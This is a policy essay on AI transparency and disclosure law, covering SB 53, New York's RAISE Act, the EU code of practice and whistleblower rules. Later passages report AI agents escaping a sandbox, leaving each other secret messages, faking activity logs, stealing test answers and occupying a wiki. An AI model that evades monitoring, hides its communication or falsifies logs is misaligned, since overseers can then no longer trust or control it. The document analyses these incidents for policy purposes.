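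The share price can reflect the chance of lawsuits, regulation or a ruinous accident, but it is almost no evidence of how likely investors think human extinction is, because an investor who expected extinction could not profit from being right. The sale does weaken one excuse for vague disclosure, which is that explicit warnings would stop a company from raising money. No one knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings, but Anthropic printed the words "existential risks to humanity" and still sold $81 billion of stock.

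The new shareholders will find it hard to demand more disclosure. According to the cover of the filing, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. In practice, outside investors can sue, sell their shares or ask questions.

As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish annual reports. The first is due by the end of March 2027, close to the end of the period in which the company had expected powerful AI, and will be a good occasion for questions. The safe harbour will cover the report's forecasts. Anthropic could use the report to say whether powerful AI has arrived and, if not, when the company now expects it and with what probability.

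## What the law makes companies disclose

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have also written disclosure rules for frontier AI companies that are meant to protect everyone else. A useful standard for judging these rules comes from two people who disagreed about regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and the policy analyst Dean Ball had taken different views of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They agreed that the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what the labs were building. Their joint article, Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), asks for four things:

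1. **News of major capabilities.** When a lab first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines it, the public should learn of this, though not how the lab did it. Otherwise only the company and perhaps a few officials might know that a world-changing system exists.
2. **The goals of training.** Companies should publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Users could then tell faults from intended behaviour, and outsiders would help find problems. Kokotajlo and Ball also think people have a democratic right to know what principles powerful systems follow.
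3. **Safety cases.** A safety case is a company's argument that its model will pursue the intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies would publish these with redactions so that scientists could criticise them, but no regulator would have to approve them.
4. **Whistleblower protection.** Employees need it to hold companies to the law and to their own promises.

Kokotajlo and Ball did not ask for forecasts or probabilities of catastrophe. Their first item gives the public less warning than a forecast, because the capability already exists when it is disclosed, but it involves much less guesswork. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar in August 2026, when it announced early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

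### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models in-house. The company decides what the framework says and can change it at any time, including by dropping promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic, for example, has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and still describes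 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which once contained the promise to pause, as voluntary.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. A risk counts as catastrophic if certain kinds of AI misuse or misbehaviour could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law doesn't require the developer to give a probability, or to publish these summaries for a model it uses only in-house.

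The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These assessments were originally going to be public, but late amendments made them confidential, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only staff with a specific need to know can read them, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them.

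The law is stricter about these summaries than about other confidential reports. It expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and from 2027 it requires anonymised annual reports on both. It has no such provisions for the summaries on internal use. If AI starts to speed up research dangerously inside a company, an emergency agency may be the only outside body to see the most relevant document.

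SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would cover a false claim to have run a safety test. It would probably not cover Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, even though the private estimate was just below a doubling. That statement was about research speed, not catastrophic risk, and the company could defend it as literally true. The ban also gives cautious lawyers another reason to recommend saying nothing.

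### Who counts as a whistleblower

Under SB 53, companies may not silence or punish "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the report.

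The law's whistleblower protections for "covered" employees apply only to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments also removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how such changes made the protections narrower than they appear.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might well not have qualified. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, has a stronger case for qualifying. Qualifying would have made little difference to either man's posts on X, because this part of the law protects reports to authorities and managers, not to the public. (California's general whistleblower law covers more employees when they report violations.) So the Act would help an employee with evidence of a specific danger more than one who wants to tell the public that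 the whole enterprise is too risky.

### A fine worth twelve minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $85,000 a minute in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 12 minutes of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity might cost more still. But the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain $100 million by releasing a model a week early.

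The laws are stronger than Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal in that they penalize companies for violating their own frameworks, but they are weaker in most other respects. California doesn't require companies to disclose a capability before releasing it or to publish a document setting out the model's goals. It requires only a summary of a risk assessment, which is less than the safety case in the proposal.

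### New York and Illinois

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

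New York puts more weight on supervision. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules, and the companies will pay for it. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*), compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a statement of who they are and who owns them. The office's power to demand more detail later could matter more than anything now in the law, but it has not yet used that power.

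Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit requirement as the main way the law goes further than those of the other two states. The audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). An audit limited to compliance could show that a company had ignored its framework, but not that the framework was too weak.

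### Europe asks for a forecast

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

This chapter requires each signatory to define tiers of risk in its safety framework and forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the forecast and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The code also requires estimates of how likely and how severe the harm from a model would be, though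 these need not be numerical.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the complete framework. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information, which would likely include the date by which a company expects a much more capable model. A signatory can therefore comply with the code without publishing that forecast.

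How useful the forecast is to the AI Office depends on the form the company chooses. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of reaching its next tier by the end of June 2027, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, and then reaches it in October 2027. Its average Brier score is

[(0.2 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)²] / 3 = 0.11

which is fairly good. A company that wrote "between 2027 and 2029" would also have been right, but the AI Office couldn't score it and would have learned much less. The code allows both answers. It also lets each company define its own tiers, so two forecasts with the same date may be about quite different models.

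Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the full code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and none of the Chinese developers graded in the AI Safety Index were on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act but can show their compliance in another way. Mistral's signature is the most surprising, since its chief executive dismisses AGI and the index found no safety framework published by the company. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office under the code without publishing it.

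The AI Act allows much larger penalties than California's law. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1.3 billion at Anthropic's 2026 revenue pace.

### Early access for the US government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

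In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials with early access to a model can test it themselves, which could give them better evidence than any company's summary. But outsiders can't judge the tests if they don't know what the government looks for or what it does with a bad result. A company could also tell customers that the government had examined its model, and the customers couldn't find out how thoroughly.

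### Who sees what

The table compares what each set of rules requires of a large developer. "Public" often means a summary that the company writes itself.

| Item | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU code, for signatories | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated capability forecast | Not required | Not required | Confidential; the public summary can omit it | Not required |
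| Risk estimate | Public summary, no number required | Public summary, no number required | Confidential, with a limited public summary | Not required |
| Strategy | Public, for managing catastrophic risk only | Public, for managing catastrophic risk only | Confidential, with a limited public summary | Not required |
| Internal use | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Not required |
| Test results | Public summary | Public summary | Confidential, with a limited public summary | Not required; the government can run its own tests |

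None of these rules requires a company to explain publicly why it is building AI that it considers dangerous. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about this are still voluntary, as is every public forecast in the cases so far.

The American laws may still spread. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation. KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a de facto national standard. Companies would then write one set of summaries, and the gaps shown in the table would apply nationwide.

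### The law's first year

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the framework called for protection against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified in the model's safety report that a high cybersecurity rating alone did not trigger the extra safeguards.

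OpenAI may have been right about what it meant by the rule. But the duty to follow a framework is weak if a company can decide what an unclear rule means in the same document that announces a new model. The attorney general could test this in court, but without clearer wording, a judge would have to determine what the company had promised before ruling on whether it broke that promise.

The Hugging Face attack in July exposed a larger gap. When a model escapes control, the company has to report it only if the escape kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

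KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, which is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's actual exclusion is narrower. Developers must report an incident in which a model uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. About two weeks after Snow spoke, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

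That looks like deception against the developer. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the state could reasonably doubt that stealing answers to a test did so. The company is the first to decide whether an incident meets this condition, and it must do so within 15 days of discovering the incident.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before it passed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well but fits the takeover of part of a German wiki less well, since agents can vandalise or occupy a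 website without obtaining anything confidential. A better definition would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system.

The most serious legal action so far came in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, around the time of reports that a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers was widening, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges that the company's safety claims are deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new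 lawsuit* (2026).

The court has not ruled on these allegations. Public nuisance and deceptive business practice were already part of Californian law, so a prosecutor could have brought such a case before SB 53. If the case succeeds, ordinary law will have done more than SB 53, with its $1 million penalty limit, to make safety claims risky.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the July incident directly to the EU's AI Office, as well as to the public. That doesn't prove that European law compelled the report, because a company under this much scrutiny might have told the regulator anyway.

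### What confidentiality buys

There is a good argument for letting companies report in private. Plaintiffs have already used Anthropic's public warnings against it in a lawsuit, and the private version of its August risk report was franker than the public one. If the law had required everything to be public, Anthropic might have written only the less frank version. Confidential filing also protects trade secrets and security details.

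But a company's frank report is useful only if readers can tell when it is wrong. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the government trusts companies to manage risks but gets the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents, and that the state should prepare for recursive self-improvement. An emergency agency that receives a company's summary of its own assessment can ask questions, but it would struggle to detect a missing experiment. To do that kind of checking at Anthropic, METR needed access like an employee's, and readers still had to trust METR about whatever Anthropic redacted.

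Public documents let many more people look for mistakes. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because it could compare a published framework with a published report. Voluntary disclosure doesn't make up for confidential documents, because the company sets the limits. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it gave METR and Redwood Research access to only 18 days of the July episode. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

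KQED asked how often models have escaped at companies that decided not to mention it, which is the hardest question for a confidential reporting system. A company that reports an escape attracts headlines and looks less safe than one that keeps quiet. Mandatory public incident reports would remove some of the advantage of keeping quiet, much as data breach laws already do for hacked companies. These reports need not reveal how a model works, so the case for keeping them secret is weaker than it is for training methods.

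Regulators could release forecasts and assessments of internal use to the public after a delay. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted version of any published document for five years, so California could extend that rule to confidential summaries and add a date for releasing them. The AI Office could publish each forecast once its deadline had passed, together with what happened. Companies would still have some reason to be careful, but an expired forecast reveals little to rivals, and companies would have a reason to write forecasts worth checking against the outcome if they knew the public would eventually see them.
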